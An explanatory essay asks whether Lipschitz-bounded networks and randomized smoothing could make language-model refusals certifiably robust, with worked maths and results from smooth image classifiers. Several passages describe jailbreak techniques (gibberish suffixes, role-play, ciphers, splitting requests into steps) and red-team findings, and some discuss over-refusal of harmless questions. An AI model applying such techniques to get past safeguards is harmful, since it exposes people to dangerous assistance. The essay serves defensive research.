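# Could bounding the smoothness of internal representations make refusal behaviour certifiably robust?

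## What a guarantee of refusal would have to say

Certified robustness is the branch of machine learning that tries to prove, rather than test, that a model's decision survives changes to its input. It began in the 2010s, after researchers found that changes too small to see could alter the label an image classifier gave a picture. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, have a related weakness. Developers train them to refuse harmful requests, such as for help making a nerve agent, but people keep finding ways to reword those requests that get an answer. Many of the proofs for image classifiers rely on smoothness, meaning that the network's output changes only slowly as the picture changes, so a small enough alteration cannot change the label. Whether smoothness could do the same for refusal depends on how a model gets from a prompt to an answer, and on exactly what one wants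 to prove.

### From a prompt to a refusal

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary, typically of tens of thousands. It converts each token in the prompt into an embedding, a vector (a list of numbers) that represents the token at the model's input. A stack of layers then transforms these vectors. Each layer also mixes information between positions, so the vector at the end of the prompt depends on everything before it. The vector of activations at a given layer and token position is an internal representation. The model uses the last layer's output to compute a score for every token in the vocabulary, turns the scores into probabilities, picks a token, adds it to the text and runs again. It generates refusals this way too, one token at a time.

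A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to comply with a harmful request it would otherwise refuse. *SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks and defences, describes a jailbreak as a transformation $T$ of a harmful request $P$ that the model refuses. The attacker sends $T(P)$ instead of $P$ and succeeds if the response fulfils the intent of $P$. The judge compares the response with $P$ rather than with $T(P)$, because the disguised prompt may look nothing like the request.

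In a suffix attack, $T$ appends a string, often gibberish, to an unchanged request. In a semantic attack, $T$ produces a role-play, a fictional frame or a fluent rewording. Both are prompt-space attacks, meaning the attacker can change the prompt but cannot edit the model's weights or internal states.

### Tests and certificates

Most of what we know about refusal comes from attacking models and counting how often the attacks succeed. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the nonprofit FAR.AI ran several hundred thousand prompts, recombined from known jailbreak techniques, against four leading models to look for universal jailbreaks, which are attacks that work on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. It found one for Grok 4.5 and one for Gemini 3.1 Pro, each for under $300. It found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding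 one for either model, if one exists, would cost more than $14,000. FAR.AI adds that this is "not a certificate of safety". The result covers only the attacks that FAR.AI ran, and with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about $10^{94}$ different twenty-token suffixes, so any test will cover only a tiny fraction of them.

Testing so far gives little reason to assume that untested prompts are safe. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on testing at the UK AI Security Institute, Davies (2025) reported a successful jailbreak of every system examined, although for some models the time needed had risen from ten minutes to seven hours within six months. Failures also occur very close to prompts that a model refuses. In *Prompt Injection Evaluations* (2026), two GPT-4-series models refused more than 94% of the time overall, but for about a third of the refused prompts, at least one small, meaning-preserving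 change got past the refusal.

A certificate is a proof, computed for a given input, that no change within a stated set alters the decision. The certified radius is the size of the largest change that the certificate covers, measured by a stated distance. A failed attack shows only that the methods tried found no way through, whereas a certificate rules out every attack inside the set, including ones not yet invented. *Is Certifying $\ell_p$ Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023) makes this its main argument for certification, which it presents as the way out of the cycle of new attacks and new defences. But the guarantee holds only inside the stated set. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that the usual certificates for images are unlikely to cover an attacker who rotates the picture, since a rotation changes a great many pixels by a lot.

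A model can be hard to fool even when no one can prove it, and valid certificates offer little protection if their radii are tiny. The field therefore reports certified robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that a model classifies correctly and certifies at a given radius. Suppose a harm detector, a classifier that labels prompts harmful or harmless, flags 96 of 100 harmful requests. Of those 96, 60 are certified against any two-token change, and the best known attack evades detection on 14 by changing two tokens. The detector then withstands all two-token changes on between 60 and 82 of the requests, a range that better proofs would narrow from below and better attacks from above.

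### The margin certificate

The obvious way to get a certificate would be to check the whole neighbourhood of an input. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on smooth networks, note that doing this exactly is NP-complete even for standard feed-forward networks, so the cost becomes prohibitive at any interesting size. A bound on the rate of change gives a cheaper proof. A function $F$ has Lipschitz bound $K$ if, for every pair of inputs $x$ and $x'$,

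$$\|F(x)-F(x')\| \le K\,\|x-x'\|.$$

The condition means that for every pair of inputs, the output changes by at most $K$ times the change in the input. Probing a network and recording the steepest change found gives only a lower bound on $K$, whereas a certificate needs an upper bound on the true rate of change.

Now take a system that refuses when a score $s(x)$ lies above a threshold $t$. Its margin is $m = s(x)-t$, the distance from the score to the threshold. If someone changes the input by $\delta$, the score falls by at most $K\|\delta\|$, so

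$$s(x+\delta) \ge s(x) - K\|\delta\| .$$

The right-hand side stays above $t$ as long as $K\|\delta\|$ is less than $m$, so no change smaller than $m/K$ can flip the decision. With a margin of $m = 3$ and a bound of $K = 2$, the certified radius is 1.5. A change of length 1 then lowers the score by at most 2, which leaves it at least 1 above the threshold. With the same margin and a bound of 200, the radius is 0.015.

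With several classes the model gives each one a score and the highest wins, so the margin is the gap between the top two. Here $K$ bounds the movement of the whole vector of scores, and the worst movement lowers the winner and raises the runner-up at the same time. If the vector moves a distance $d$ in the direction that closes the gap fastest, each of the two scores shifts by $d/\sqrt{2}$, one down and one up, and the gap shrinks by $\sqrt{2}\,d$. The certified radius in Euclidean distance is therefore

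$$\frac{\text{top score} - \text{second score}}{\sqrt{2}\,K}.$$

Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026) give the full proof in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* and trace the result to work from 2018. If $K=2$ and a system scores "refuse" at 5, "comply" at 2 and "ask for details" at 1.2, the radius is $3/(2\sqrt{2})$, or about 1.06. Once $K$ is known, computing the radius takes one ordinary run of the model.

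A large margin alone does not protect a network. Brau and colleagues plot the margin of an ordinary image network, a ResNet-56, around one picture. It starts at 10.2 and reaches zero within a distance of about 0.07, a loss of roughly 146 per unit of distance. They also show a network with $K=1$ whose certified radius for the same picture is 0.24, which by the formula corresponds to a margin of only about 0.34. This second network is safer, even though its margin is thirty times smaller. A small $K$ alone is not enough either, because dividing all of a network's scores by a thousand divides both $K$ and the margin by a thousand and leaves the radius unchanged.

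If one map has bound $K_1$ and the next has bound $K_2$, the two in sequence have a bound of at most $K_1K_2$, so multiplying the bounds of all the layers gives a bound for a deep network. For a layer that multiplies its input by a matrix, the bound is the matrix's spectral norm, the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. The product is easy to compute but usually much too high, because it covers the worst case, in which every layer stretches vectors in the direction the previous layer has already stretched them. Suppose one layer doubles the horizontal part of a vector and halves the vertical part, and the next layer does the reverse. The product bound is 4, although the two layers together leave every vector unchanged. The excess compounds with depth. Thirty layers with a bound of 1.5 each give a product of about 190,000.

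### The chain from prompt to answer

This could be enough for an image classifier, since its input is already a vector and its output is a label. A language model takes discrete input and produces a long text. Four links connect the input to the text, and a bound on the internal representations controls only part of this chain.

| Link | What limits the change across it | Does a bound on the representations cover it? |
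|---|---|---|
| Prompt to embeddings | How many tokens change, and how far apart their embeddings lie | No |
| Embeddings to internal representation | The product of the layers' Lipschitz bounds | Yes |
| Internal representation to refusal score | The length of the refusal direction | Yes, once the direction is fixed |
| Refusal score to generated answer | No Lipschitz bound, since the choice of a token is a jump | No |

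The refusal score comes from a direction in the internal representations along which refused and accepted prompts differ. Researchers commonly estimate it, as *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) describes, by subtracting the mean activation on benign prompts from the mean activation on harmful prompts that the model refuses. Call the direction $r$, the representation $h$, and the score $s = r\cdot h$. If $r$ has length 1, the score cannot move further than $h$ does, so this link costs nothing. Write $E(p)$ for the embeddings of a prompt $p$, and $K$ for the Lipschitz bound of the layers between the embeddings and $h$. (Standard attention, the part of a layer that mixes positions, has no finite bound over all possible inputs, so $K$ presupposes a modified design or a restricted range of inputs.) For two prompts $p$ and $p'$ the links multiply:

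$$|s(p)-s(p')| \;\le\; \|r\|\times K\times\|E(p)-E(p')\|.$$

The last factor is where text differs from images. An attacker can darken a pixel by a thousandth but cannot change a word by a thousandth. The smallest possible edit replaces one token with another, and the embeddings jump by whatever distance separates the two. If no two embeddings in the vocabulary lie further apart than $D$, then swapping $k$ tokens moves the embeddings by at most $D\sqrt{k}$, and the refusal score is sure to stay above its threshold when

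$$k < \left(\frac{m}{KD}\right)^2 .$$

Suppose the margin is 6 and $D$ is 1.5. The certificate covers any 15 token swaps when $K=1$, but only any single swap when $K=3$. When $K=5$, it covers even a single swap only if the replacement's embedding lies less than 1.2 from the original. The certificate would still hold for a ball of vectors, but hardly any of those vectors would correspond to a prompt that someone could type.

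In *Probing the Embedding Space of Transformers via Minimal Token Perturbations*, Conti, Astruc and colleagues (2025) replaced single tokens in film reviews with their nearest neighbours in the vocabulary and tracked the effect through the layers of BERT, a small twelve-layer model used as a sentiment classifier. Rare tokens caused larger shifts than common ones, and the average shift grew through every layer except the last. These results don't set an upper limit, because they are averages for the mildest possible edits in a model far smaller than a chatbot. They do suggest that ordinary training produces layers that amplify changes, while a certificate would need layers that limit them.

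Insertions are harder to measure than swaps. An extra word at the start of a prompt shifts every later token, so the two versions differ at nearly every position. Ordinary vector distances are also undefined between prompts of different lengths. Luo and colleagues observe that a Lipschitz bound for text needs a distance made for text, such as edit distance, which is the least number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one string into another.

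The model's output poses a different difficulty. A label or a chosen token changes abruptly when two scores cross, and a function that jumps has no Lipschitz bound; only the underlying scores can have one. Suppose the model always takes the highest-scoring token, and the first word of a refusal leads the first word of a compliant answer by 3.01 to 3.00. A shift of 0.01 can then change the opening word, and the model generates the rest of the answer from that new opening. Applying the margin certificate to every token would prove that the wording stays exactly the same, but a guarantee of refusal doesn't need identical wording, and the certificate would fail as soon as two synonyms had nearly equal scores.

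The refusal score is also just a summary of $h$, and the model uses the rest of $h$ too when it generates its answer. A stable score therefore implies a stable refusal only if the score determines what the model writes.

Most deployed models sample their tokens at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers. In *Refusal Is Not Robustness*, Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues (2026) measured how probable harmful answers can be even when a model is observed to refuse. They took four open models that gave no harmful answer to any of 100 harmful requests when always choosing the likeliest token. For each request they built a tree of likely continuations, had a judge mark the harmful ones, and added up their probabilities. The total was 0.004 for two Qwen2.5 models and 0.211 for Mistral-7B. When they wrapped the requests in 18 jailbreak templates and took the worst template, the total was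 about 0.91 for the Qwen models and 0.78 for Mistral. The Qwen models' advantage on the plain requests did not survive a change of prompt, which is the same lesson as the ResNet's large margin, applied to whole answers.

### Three questions for any certificate

A guarantee of refusal would have to specify which prompts it covers. Certificates apply to a set of prompts defined in advance, nearly always by how many characters or tokens have been changed. Jailbreaks keep the intent of a request but can change everything else. Most attacks in the survey by Xu and colleagues rewrite the whole prompt, through role-play, persuasion, ciphers or a conversation over several turns, and many of the resulting prompts share few tokens with the original. Users can also split a harmful request into smaller steps, as BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions, and then there may be no single prompt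 that is close to one the model refuses.

Enlarging the set does not always improve the guarantee, because a larger set can take in harmless questions. "How do I poison the rats in my cellar?" is one word away from the same question about guests. A proof that the model refuses every one-word variant of the question about guests also proves that it refuses the question about rats. The certificate then guarantees some over-refusal, meaning the refusal of harmless requests.

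*Is the bound small enough to be useful?* The certified radius, which is the margin divided by the bound $K$, has to be compared with the size of the edits that real attacks make. A certificate that covers two swapped tokens does not cover an attack that appends twenty. Smoothness can also reduce accuracy. By definition, if the embeddings of the rat question and the guest question are a distance $d$ apart, their scores can differ by at most $Kd$. The margins on the harmless and harmful sides can add up to no more than that, so the two certified radii cannot add up to more than $d$. Lowering $K$ squeezes both margins, and a model with a very low $K$ may be unable to tell the two questions apart with any confidence. Each guarantee should therefore be reported with the accuracy it loses and the computation it requires.

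A guarantee of refusal would have to specify whether it certifies that the answer is harmless or certifies only a proxy for that. Users and regulators care whether the output helps with the harmful request, but a proof can handle only something simpler, such as a detector's label, a score along the refusal direction, or the first few tokens of the reply. Each of these can stay the same while the answer becomes harmful. Even a refusal in the final answer can be a proxy, because harmful assistance can appear in a model's visible reasoning before it declines. For this reason, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) judge the reasoning separately from the final answer in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*.

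Even a certificate for exactly the right property proves only that a decision is stable, not that it is correct. Brau and colleagues write that if a model is confidently mistaken about an input, the certificate guarantees that it stays mistaken throughout the neighbourhood. Cullen and colleagues point out that a successful attack can therefore be certified too. In use, a chatbot receives the disguised prompt $T(P)$ and never sees $P$. If it complies with $T(P)$ by a wide margin, a certificate computed at that prompt proves that it would also comply with every close variant. A guarantee of refusal has to start with requests that people have already judged harmful and certify a region around each. It proves nothing about prompts outside those regions.

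Cullen and colleagues also give the extreme case of a classifier that returns the same label for every input, so every point can be certified but the certificates are useless. A chatbot that refuses everything would likewise have an unlimited certified radius on every harmful request. A certified refusal rate therefore means little without the rate at which the same system refuses harmless requests.

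## Image classifiers built to be smooth

The margin certificate suits images better than text, and researchers have spent about ten years building image networks with a small, known Lipschitz bound. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) reports the strongest result so far, scaling such a network to two billion parameters. Its design indicates what smoothness can achieve under favourable conditions, and how much of that depends on working with images.

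### Why orthogonal matrices make the bound tight

Multiplying the layers' bounds gives a valid bound for any ordinary image network, but it is usually too loose to be useful. In *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, Scaman and Virmaux (2018) trained a ten-layer network on a toy problem with two inputs, small enough to search for the steepest slope on a grid. They found a slope of about 17, while the product of the layers' spectral norms was 19,248. For AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, the product was 36 million. With that bound, a margin of 10 gives a certified radius of about 0.0000002.

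The product is accurate only when the layers' directions of greatest stretch line up, and in practice they tend to be misaligned. Scaman and Virmaux analysed an idealised case in which each layer stretches one random direction far more than the rest. In that case, the product overstates the true bound by a factor of about $\pi$ for each activation layer (the nonlinear step between two matrices), which compounds to about a hundredfold for a network with five matrices.

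Orthogonal matrices remove the problem. A square matrix $W$ is orthogonal if $W^\top W = I$, and then

$$\|Wx\|^2 = x^\top W^\top W x = \|x\|^2 .$$

Such a matrix rotates or reflects vectors without changing their length. It stretches no direction more than any other, so misalignment between matrices cannot make the bound loose, and the product $1\times 1\times\dots\times 1 = 1$ is the exact bound for any number of these matrices in a row.

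Capping the largest stretch of each layer at 1 would also keep the product at or below 1, but the layers could then shrink some directions. If each of 32 layers shrinks the difference between a cat and a dog by 10%, only about 3% of it is left at the end, and the margin shrinks with it. Small stretch factors also weaken the gradients that the network learns from, so *LipSSD* (2026), a smooth object detector, keeps all the stretch factors of each layer close to 1.

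Brau and colleagues sort methods for making orthogonal layers by where the constraint is applied. Parseval Networks, from 2017, added a penalty to the training loss for departing from orthogonality, which is simple but makes the layers only approximately orthogonal. In most later designs, the optimiser adjusts an unconstrained matrix $\theta$, which is then converted by a formula such as $\exp(\theta-\theta^\top)$ whose result is always orthogonal. This conversion runs on every forward and backward pass of training, so large models took a lot of computation to train. LipNeXt builds the constraint into the optimiser instead.

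### How LipNeXt works

Ordinary training subtracts a small multiple of the gradient from each weight matrix, and the result is generally no longer orthogonal. Hu and colleagues first remove the part of the gradient that points away from the set of orthogonal matrices. From the remainder they build a skew-symmetric matrix $A$, meaning that $A^\top=-A$. The exponential of such a matrix is always orthogonal, and so is the product of two orthogonal matrices, so the update

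$$X_{\text{new}} = X\exp(A)$$

rotates the weights and never leaves the set.

Computing the exponential exactly is slow, but large models train with small steps, so $A$ is small and the first terms of the series approximate it well. When the Frobenius norm of $A$ (the root of the sum of its squared entries) is below 0.05, Hu and colleagues use $I + A + \tfrac12A^2$. They add further terms for larger steps and compute the full exponential only when the norm reaches 1. Multiplying the short series by its own transpose gives $I+\tfrac14A^4$, which differs from the identity by less than two millionths for a step below 0.05, so the matrix stays almost orthogonal. These errors accumulate because they always make vectors slightly longer, so the optimiser replaces each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one once per pass through the training data.

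These matrices mix the channels, the numbers that describe one position in the image. A classifier also has to combine information from different positions, and most image networks do this with convolutions. Each output of a convolution is a weighted sum of neighbouring values, with the same small grid of weights, the kernel, used at every position. Hu and colleagues give a theorem that a convolution on a single channel whose edges wrap around preserves every distance if and only if its kernel has exactly one non-zero weight, equal to 1 or −1. A convolution that preserves distances in this setting can therefore only shift the image and perhaps reverse its sign.

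Shifts preserve distances because they only reorder the values. The published proof of the converse, that a convolution which preserves distances must be a shift up to sign, has a gap. It shows that the squared weights sum to 1 and that the weights themselves sum to 1 or −1, and concludes that there can be only one non-zero weight. But the weights 2/3, 2/3 and −1/3 meet both conditions, and a convolution with these weights preserves every distance on a ring of three pixels. The theorem is true for a kernel of width $k$ if the image is at least $2k-1$ pixels wide, as it normally is. Preserving distances then requires that when the kernel is multiplied weight by weight with any shifted copy of itself, the products sum to zero. If the kernel had two or more non-zero weights, the copy could be shifted until only one outermost non-zero weight from each overlapped, and their product would not be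 zero. The gap doesn't affect the certificate, which needs only the fact that shifts preserve distances.

LipNeXt therefore replaces convolutions with shifts. Each block moves a sixteenth of the channels one step in each of the four directions and leaves the other three quarters in place. An orthogonal matrix $R$ mixes the channels beforehand and its transpose unmixes them afterwards, so each block can move a different blend of features. When Hu and colleagues removed the shifts, accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, fell from 85.0% to 62.2%. When they shifted every channel, it fell to 79.0%, possibly because the network then lost information about where features had been.

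A stack of orthogonal matrices and shifts would still amount to one big matrix, so the network also needs a nonlinear step. LipNeXt takes the absolute value of three quarters of the channels and leaves the rest alone. Since $\big||a|-|b|\big|\le|a-b|$, this can't increase any distance. The more usual activation, ReLU, sets negative numbers to zero. It has a bound of 1 too, but it erases the difference between any two negative numbers, whereas the absolute value keeps their sizes. One full block computes

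$$Z=\sigma\big(MR^\top S(R(X+p))+b\big),$$

where $X$ holds the image features, $p$ is a learned marker for each position, $S$ is the shift, $M$ is a second orthogonal matrix, $b$ is a constant and $\sigma$ is the nonlinearity. Adding constants doesn't change distances, so the block has a bound of 1. At the end, the network reduces each channel to the root of the sum of its squares over all positions, which also has a bound of 1.

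The design leaves out attention, the component that made transformers successful. Attention computes weights from products of the input vectors and then applies those weights to the same vectors. This multiplies the input by itself, so the slope can grow without limit, as the slope $2x$ of $x^2$ does. Replacing the products with distances makes attention Lipschitz, but the bound gets worse as the sequence gets longer. *LipShiFT* (Menon, Franco and Günnemann, 2025) reports a certified robust accuracy of 33.1% on CIFAR-10 for a transformer with distance-based attention, and 63.2% at the same radius for its own network, which uses shifts instead of attention. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

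### Accuracy at each radius

Hu and colleagues train with a loss that rewards margins large enough to certify, since a small bound alone doesn't give a useful radius. The table gives percentages for their largest model in each setting. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the network classifies correctly. The radii are Euclidean distances with colour values scaled from 0 to 1, and a dash marks a radius they did not report.

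| Test set and training | Parameters | Clean accuracy | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 72/255 | Certified at 108/255 | Certified at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 256 million | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 | – |
| CIFAR-10, with generated images | 512 million | 92.7 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 55.8 | – |
| CIFAR-100 | 256 million | 57.4 | 44.1 | 31.9 | 22.2 | – |
| CIFAR-100, with generated images | 512 million | 63.6 | 55.2 | 39.2 | 28.3 | – |
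| Tiny-ImageNet | 256 million | 45.5 | 35.0 | 25.9 | 18.0 | – |
| ImageNet, trained for 36/255 | 2 billion | 57.0 | 41.2 | – | – | – |
| ImageNet, trained for 1 | 2 billion | 41.0 | – | – | – | 22.4 |

Menon and colleagues list a certified robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 of 58.3% at radius 36/255 for a network from 2019, and 81.7% for LipNeXt. Much of the recent progress comes from training on extra images made by a generative model, which raised the accuracy of LiResNet, an earlier smooth network, from 69.8% to 78.1%.

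LipNeXt's headline gain on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes, is at radius 1, where certified accuracy rises from 14.2% to 22.4%. The older figure comes from a LiResNet with 51 million parameters, about a fortieth of LipNeXt's size, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of a better design from that of a much bigger model. At radius 36/255, LipNeXt reaches 41.2%, against 37.6% for BRONet, a 2025 design with 86 million parameters. But BRONet reached 40.7% when it was also trained on generated images, which cuts LipNeXt's lead to half a point.

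Scale helps. Going from one billion parameters to two raised certified robust accuracy at radius 1 by 1.3 points. On a subset of 400 ImageNet classes, making a 32-layer network four times wider, which takes about sixteen times as many parameters, raised it from 22.9% to 30.0% at the same radius. Adding layers stopped helping sooner than adding width, with no gain from 64 layers to 128. On CIFAR-10 without generated images, quadrupling the parameters from 64 million to 256 million raised accuracy by 2 points at the smallest radius but lowered it by 2.6 at the largest. Hu and colleagues attribute this to overfitting on a small data set.

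Unconstrained networks are still far more accurate. *DINOv3* (2025) reports 99.6% on CIFAR-10 and 96.0% on CIFAR-100, and *Xray-Visual Models* (2026) reports 89.3% on ImageNet, in each case with a linear classifier on top of a pretrained network. LipNeXt's best figures on the same three datasets are 92.7%, 63.6% and 57.0%. The gap is about 7 points with ten classes and more than 30 with a hundred or a thousand, and the ImageNet model trained for radius 1 is 48 points behind. Some of the gap must be due to data, since the unconstrained models were pretrained on far larger collections of images.

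### How small the radii are

An image of 224 by 224 pixels, the usual size for ImageNet classifiers, has 150,528 colour values. A Euclidean change of 1, spread evenly, moves each value by $1/\sqrt{150{,}528}\approx 0.0026$, or about two thirds of one grey level out of 255, which is too small to see. At radius 36/255, the change is less than a tenth of a level. An attacker can also concentrate the change, but turning a single pixel from black to white changes three colour values by 1 each, a distance of $\sqrt3\approx1.73$, which is outside even the larger ImageNet radius.

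These certificates cover only tiny distances, but a picture's true label hardly ever changes within them, so the classifier's answer shouldn't either. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) compared every CIFAR-10 test image with every training image of a different class. Every such pair differed by at least 0.22 in some colour value, so the Euclidean distance between them was also at least 0.22, which is larger than the certified radius of 36/255 (about 0.14). Yang and colleagues also prove that when classes are this well separated, a classifier can be both smooth and perfectly accurate. It can measure the distance from the input to the nearest example of each class and choose the closest class, and it is smooth because those distances can't change faster than the input moves.

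### Why smooth networks are less accurate

If an accurate and smooth classifier exists, something else must explain the gap. Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2021) argue in *Pay attention to your loss* that a network with a bound of 1 can draw class boundaries as complicated as an ordinary network's, so rigidity does not explain it. Every ordinary network has some Lipschitz constant $L$, and dividing all its scores by $L$ gives a network with a constant of 1 that assigns the same labels. They also trained a network with a bound of 1 on CIFAR-100 images with random labels, and it memorised 99.96% of them.

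*LiST* (2026) argues instead that fixing the Lipschitz constant at 1 often stops networks from producing the large margins that certification needs. The disagreement is about training, because rescaling the scores leaves every certified radius unchanged but changes how strongly the usual training loss responds to a given margin. Béthune and colleagues found that accuracy depends heavily on the loss's temperature, which *LiST* treats as another form of the Lipschitz constant.

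A shortage of data looks like a bigger obstacle. Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, construct a problem in which each input has many large features and one tiny one. The sign of the tiny feature determines the label, so an accurate classifier is easy to learn. A robust classifier can't rely on that feature, because a small change to the input can erase it. It has to use the large features instead, and because the label is an arbitrary function of them, learning it takes a number of examples exponential in the number of features. Real images have a milder version of the problem. When Prach and Lampert kept only directions in which CIFAR-10 images barely vary, ordinary networks still classified the images well. Smooth networks could fit their training images robustly but did much worse on new ones. Brau and colleagues report that, in Prach and Lampert's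 measurements, doubling the CIFAR-10 training set adds about 5 points of certified robust accuracy.

A year earlier, Hu, Leino and colleagues (2023) had concluded nearly the opposite in *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness*: that the best smooth networks underfit and needed more capacity. LipNeXt's results suggest that each conclusion was right for different cases. More parameters kept helping on ImageNet, which has plenty of images, but began to hurt at the larger radii on CIFAR-10.

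### What carries over to refusal

A smooth network gives its answer and its certified radius in a single run, whereas Gaussian smoothing, the rival method, can take up to 100,000 runs per input, according to *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (2021). This saving in compute would be just as useful in a chatbot.

The certificate relies on a correct bound and correct arithmetic. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, showed that earlier certification programs could issue false certificates. Many of them estimate spectral norms by a method that approaches the true value from below, which makes the radius too large. Orthogonal weights remove the need for that estimate, but not the rounding errors in the computation. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, searched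 for false certificates caused by rounding alone. In normally trained networks he found them only at radii around a millionth or less. When he altered the weights of a CIFAR-10 network to magnify the rounding, 7.9% of its certificates at the standard radius were false. An attacker who controls only the prompt can't change the weights, so the result for normally trained networks is the relevant one. However, Murray's networks ran at higher precision than the 16-bit format in which LipNeXt trains. Brau and colleagues caution that LipNeXt's bound therefore depends on the arithmetic of the whole pipeline.

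A chatbot receives only the disguised prompt, never the original request, and the image work also suggests a way around this. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) considers an attacker who flips an image's label by changing the image by at most $\varepsilon$. The new label was not ahead on the original image, and the change can have increased its lead by at most $\sqrt2K\varepsilon$, so the altered image's margin cannot exceed that amount. A system that declines to answer whenever the margin is at most $\sqrt2K\varepsilon$ will therefore catch every successful attack of size at most $\varepsilon$, without needing the original image.

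This rule leads to a form of over-refusal, because the classifier also rejects unaltered images that it cannot certify. When trained for radius 1, LipNeXt classifies 41.0% of ImageNet images correctly but certifies only 22.4%, so it would reject 45% of the unaltered images that it gets right. Zhang and colleagues tried the idea on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, using an estimate instead of a proven bound. At a radius of 0.5, the network rejected 93.6% of unaltered images, which fell to 32.2% after adversarial training.

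Much of the LipNeXt design would be hard to adapt to language. Chatbots depend on attention, which LipNeXt replaces with shifts that move information only one position per block. After 32 blocks, information has moved at most 32 positions, which is enough to cross a small picture but not a prompt of several thousand tokens.

The input is a greater difficulty, because LipNeXt's certificates cover changes of a fraction of a grey level in every pixel, and text has no equivalent of such changes. The image radii also work because they are far smaller than the distance between a picture of a cat and one of a dog. In text, one word can make a harmless question harmful, so there may be no distance that is large enough to cover real attacks but small enough that the right answer stays the same.

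## Adding random noise to images and image features

LipNeXt gets its smoothness from the design of its layers, so it can't be applied to an existing model. Randomized smoothing can, because it replaces the model's decision with a vote over many randomly altered copies of the input. The vote is smooth even if the model is not. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019), Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved the exact guarantee for Gaussian noise, which follows a bell curve. Researchers have since applied randomized smoothing to vision-language models, which are chatbots that read pictures as well as text, and to the features these models extract from a picture.

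### A vote over noisy copies

Take a picture $x$ and any classifier $f$, called the base model. Add an independent random number with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$ to every colour value, run $f$ on the result, and repeat with fresh noise. The smoothed classifier returns the label that $f$ gives most often. Let $p$ be the share of all possible noisy copies that get the winning label. If $p$ is more than a half, the smoothed classifier returns the same label for every picture closer to $x$ than

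$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

Here $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below $z$, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is its inverse. A bare majority gives a radius of zero, because $\Phi^{-1}(0.5)=0$. With noise of $\sigma=0.5$ and a vote share of at least 0.99, $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is at least 2.33, so the certified radius is about 1.16.

To prove this, suppose an attacker shifts the image by $\delta$, which shifts all its noisy copies by the same amount. The label stays the same if $f$ still assigns it to more than half of the shifted copies. Since $f$ can't be checked on every input, the proof uses the worst base model consistent with the observed vote. This model assigns the winning label to a region that contains a share $p$ of the original noisy copies and as few as possible of the shifted ones.

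The best points to put in that region are those that are much likelier under the original cloud than under the shifted cloud. How much likelier depends only on a point's position along the direction of $\delta$, and the points furthest back have the highest ratio. Filling the region from the back until it holds a share $p$ of the original cloud gives a half-space, meaning everything on one side of a flat boundary perpendicular to $\delta$. The boundary lies $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$ in front of $x$. Moving the cloud forward brings its centre closer to the boundary, and the half-space then holds a share

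$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac{\|\delta\|}{\sigma}\right)$$

of the shifted cloud. This falls to exactly one half when $\|\delta\|$ reaches $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$. In the example above, a change of length 0.5 leaves the winning label with at least 91% of the votes, and a change of length 1 leaves it with at least 63%.

A half-space is a possible base model, so no one can prove a larger radius from the vote share alone. A better certificate would need some further fact about the model.

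### Why the vote is smooth for any base model

The theorem is a case of the margin certificate. Let $h$ be any function with values between 0 and 1, for instance 1 where the base model refuses and 0 where it complies, and let $\hat h(x)$ be its average over the noise $\varepsilon$. The slope of this average in a direction $u$ of length 1 is

$$u\cdot\nabla\hat h(x)=\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[h(x+\varepsilon)\,(\varepsilon\cdot u)\big].$$

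The formula contains no derivative of $h$, because moving $x$ only changes how much weight each value of $h$ gets. The base model can therefore be arbitrarily steep, or even discontinuous.

For a given average $p$, the slope is greatest when $h$ equals 1 exactly where $\varepsilon\cdot u$ is largest, which is again a half-space. The slope is then $\tfrac1\sigma$ times the height of the Gaussian curve at $\Phi^{-1}(p)$. Passing the average through $\Phi^{-1}$ divides the slope by that height, so the score $\Phi^{-1}(\hat h(x))$ has a Lipschitz bound of $1/\sigma$ for every base model. The score's threshold is 0, so the margin is $\Phi^{-1}(p)$, and dividing the margin by the bound gives $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$.

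The vote share itself is also Lipschitz, but using it directly certifies a smaller radius. With $\sigma=0.5$, its Lipschitz constant is at most about 0.80, so a share of 0.99, which is 0.49 above the threshold, certifies a radius of only 0.61. The rescaling nearly doubles this radius.

Smoothing is attractive for large models because it needs no change to the architecture, but the base model has to recognise very noisy images. On an image with 150,528 colour values, noise with $\sigma=0.5$ has a typical length of about 194, more than 160 times the certified radius of 1.16.

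### What sampling costs

No one can compute a neural network's vote share $p$ exactly, so Cohen and colleagues run the network on $n$ noisy copies of the input, count the votes and calculate a lower bound on $p$ that holds with a chosen confidence. All $n$ copies agree with probability $p^n$, so at 99.9% confidence even a unanimous vote shows only that $p$ is at least $0.001^{1/n}$. For a given $n$, this limits the radius that can be certified, however robust the model is.

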